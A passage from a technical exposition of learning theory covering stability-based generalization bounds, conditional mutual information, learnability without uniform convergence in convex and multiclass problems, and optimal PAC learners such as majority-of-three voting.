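where Rad_J(W) is the Rademacher complexity of W on J fresh examples. Once J examples have been replaced, the new set is independent of the old ones, so ordinary symmetrization works on those J examples. The term 2Jβ pays for the change of set.

For a class fixed in advance, β = 0, and setting J = n gives the classical inequality. If W contains one model, the complexity is 0, and setting J = 1 gives a bound of 2β. Between these cases, a larger J lowers the complexity and raises the stability term. If β = 1/n and the complexity falls like 1/√J, the best J is of order n^(2/3) and the bound is of order n^(−1/3). With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/3) is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n, ignoring constants.

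The assumption on β is strong. Tuci and colleagues derive a worst-case β of order T²/n for T steps on smooth convex losses. With 100 steps and 10,000 examples, T²/n is 1, ignoring constants. In their experiments, though, the estimated β fell as n grew.

Other bounds put a price on the dependence instead of limiting it. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, compare several. One requires a prior distribution over sets of models, chosen before seeing the data. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL between the distribution of sets that training produces and this prior. For losses between 0 and 1 and the best choice of a free parameter, the terms besides the complexity are

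3 √( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With KL = 0, this is the confidence term in the data-dependent Rademacher bound for a fixed class. Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound on such information terms is known for the optimizers practitioners use on deep networks, which is the reason for assuming stability instead.

### Learning where uniform convergence fails

In binary classification, these methods can't make more classes learnable. Suppose a class shatters 100n points, and we label them by coin tosses. Some rule in the class makes no errors, but any learner with n examples must guess on at least 99% of the points, so its expected error is at least 0.495. So if the VC dimension is infinite, no learner has a sample size that suffices for every distribution. Since a finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence, a class is learnable over all distributions exactly when it has uniform convergence.

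This equivalence fails in stochastic convex optimization, where the learner chooses a vector w and the loss is a convex function of w. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan showed in 2010 that such a problem can be learnable without uniform convergence. For example, let w have length at most 1 and infinitely many coordinates, and let each training example be an infinite list of coin tosses, one per coordinate. The loss is the length of w after zeroing every coordinate whose toss is tails. In any finite sample, there is some coordinate whose toss is tails in every example. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere has training error 0 and true error 1/2, and empirical risk minimization may return it.

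Regularization solves the problem. If we add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training error, the minimizer in this example is the zero vector, which has true error 0. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) explains that this works more generally because the added term makes the learner stable, and stability is enough for learning.

The proof uses the ghost sample one example at a time. Let ĥ^(i) be the model trained with Z′_i in place of Z_i. Since Z_i and Z′_i are exchangeable, the expected loss of ĥ on Z′_i equals that of ĥ^(i) on Z_i. Hence

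E [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] = (1/n) Σ E [ ℓ(ĥ^(i), Z_i) − ℓ(ĥ, Z_i) ]

If replacing one training example never changes the loss on any point by more than β, the expected gap between true and training loss is at most β, and the proof needs no supremum. For 1-Lipschitz convex losses, the regularized minimizer has β = 4/(λn), a known result restated in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018). The regularizer adds at most λ/2 to the error, so the best λ gives an expected excess error of at most √(8/n). With 10,000 examples, this bound is about 0.028 in any number of dimensions, whereas uniform convergence in d dimensions can't be faster than order √(d/n).

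CMI does not explain this success in general. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) proves that for every learner that needs only the optimal number of examples, the CMI bound is vacuous on some high-dimensional problem. The model a good learner produces may have to reveal much of the sample. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) addresses such problems by measuring the information in a randomly projected and rounded copy of the model.

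In classification with many labels, a class can also be learnable without uniform convergence. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) shows that some empirical risk minimizers learn a class on which others fail. For example, take a million inputs, and for each set A of inputs let h_A output the label "A" on members of A and "none" elsewhere. Seeing the label "A" once identifies the whole rule. Suppose the correct label is always "none". One minimizer returns the rule that always outputs "none". Another returns h_A, where A is the set of all inputs missing from the sample. This rule also has training error 0, but after 10,000 examples it errs on about 99% of inputs.

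The cautious minimizer works whichever rule is correct. Given the pairs, it can output only the correct rule or the rule that always outputs "none". Its CMI is therefore at most ln 2, and its expected error is at most 1/n. With finitely many labels, minimizers differ only in how many examples they need. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) finds some that need more than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of labels.

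### Optimal learners for VC classes

Even in binary classification, uniform convergence can give a slower rate than the best possible one. When some rule in the class fits all the labels, uniform convergence guarantees an error of order d ln(n/d)/n for every rule with zero training error, and for some classes and learners the logarithmic factor is necessary. The best possible rate is (d + ln(1/δ))/n. Steve Hanneke achieved it in 2016 with a vote among many classifiers, building on work by Hans Simon.

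Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that three classifiers are enough. The learner splits the sample into thirds, trains a classifier with zero training error on each and takes a majority vote. Let p(x) be the probability that a given one of these classifiers errs on the input x. The classifiers train on separate data, so any given pair both err on x with probability p(x)². The vote errs only if both classifiers in at least one of the three pairs err, so its expected error is at most 3 E p(X)².

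Squaring p(X) removes the logarithms of n from the bound. Up to a constant, the probability that p(X) exceeds a is at most d ln(e/a)/(an). The expected error of a single classifier is the integral of this probability over a, but the integral of the bound diverges at zero because of the factor 1/a, and cutting it off near zero leaves logarithms of n. The integrand for E p(X)² has an extra factor 2a, which cancels the 1/a and leaves a constant times d/n. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy extend the argument to higher moments to get a bound that holds with high probability.

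Their proof still uses uniform convergence, applying a VC bound inside the region where p(x) > a to limit how often p(X) is large. The constant in the theorem is 10 million, so for half-spaces in ten dimensions at 95% confidence, the bound is vacuous below about 140 million examples. The relative-deviation bound has a worse rate but already gives 0.039 at 10,000 examples.

In *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023), Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues start instead from the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which predicts the label of one point from the labels of the others. A leave-one-out argument, like the one for the generalized portrait, bounds the algorithm's expected error by d/n. Some versions of the algorithm still fail too often for a high-probability guarantee, so they combine predictors trained on initial segments of the sample of different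 lengths.

The improvement disappears when no rule in the class fits all the labels and the guarantee must hold for every distribution. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that, by chaining, empirical risk minimization in this setting needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best possible learner.
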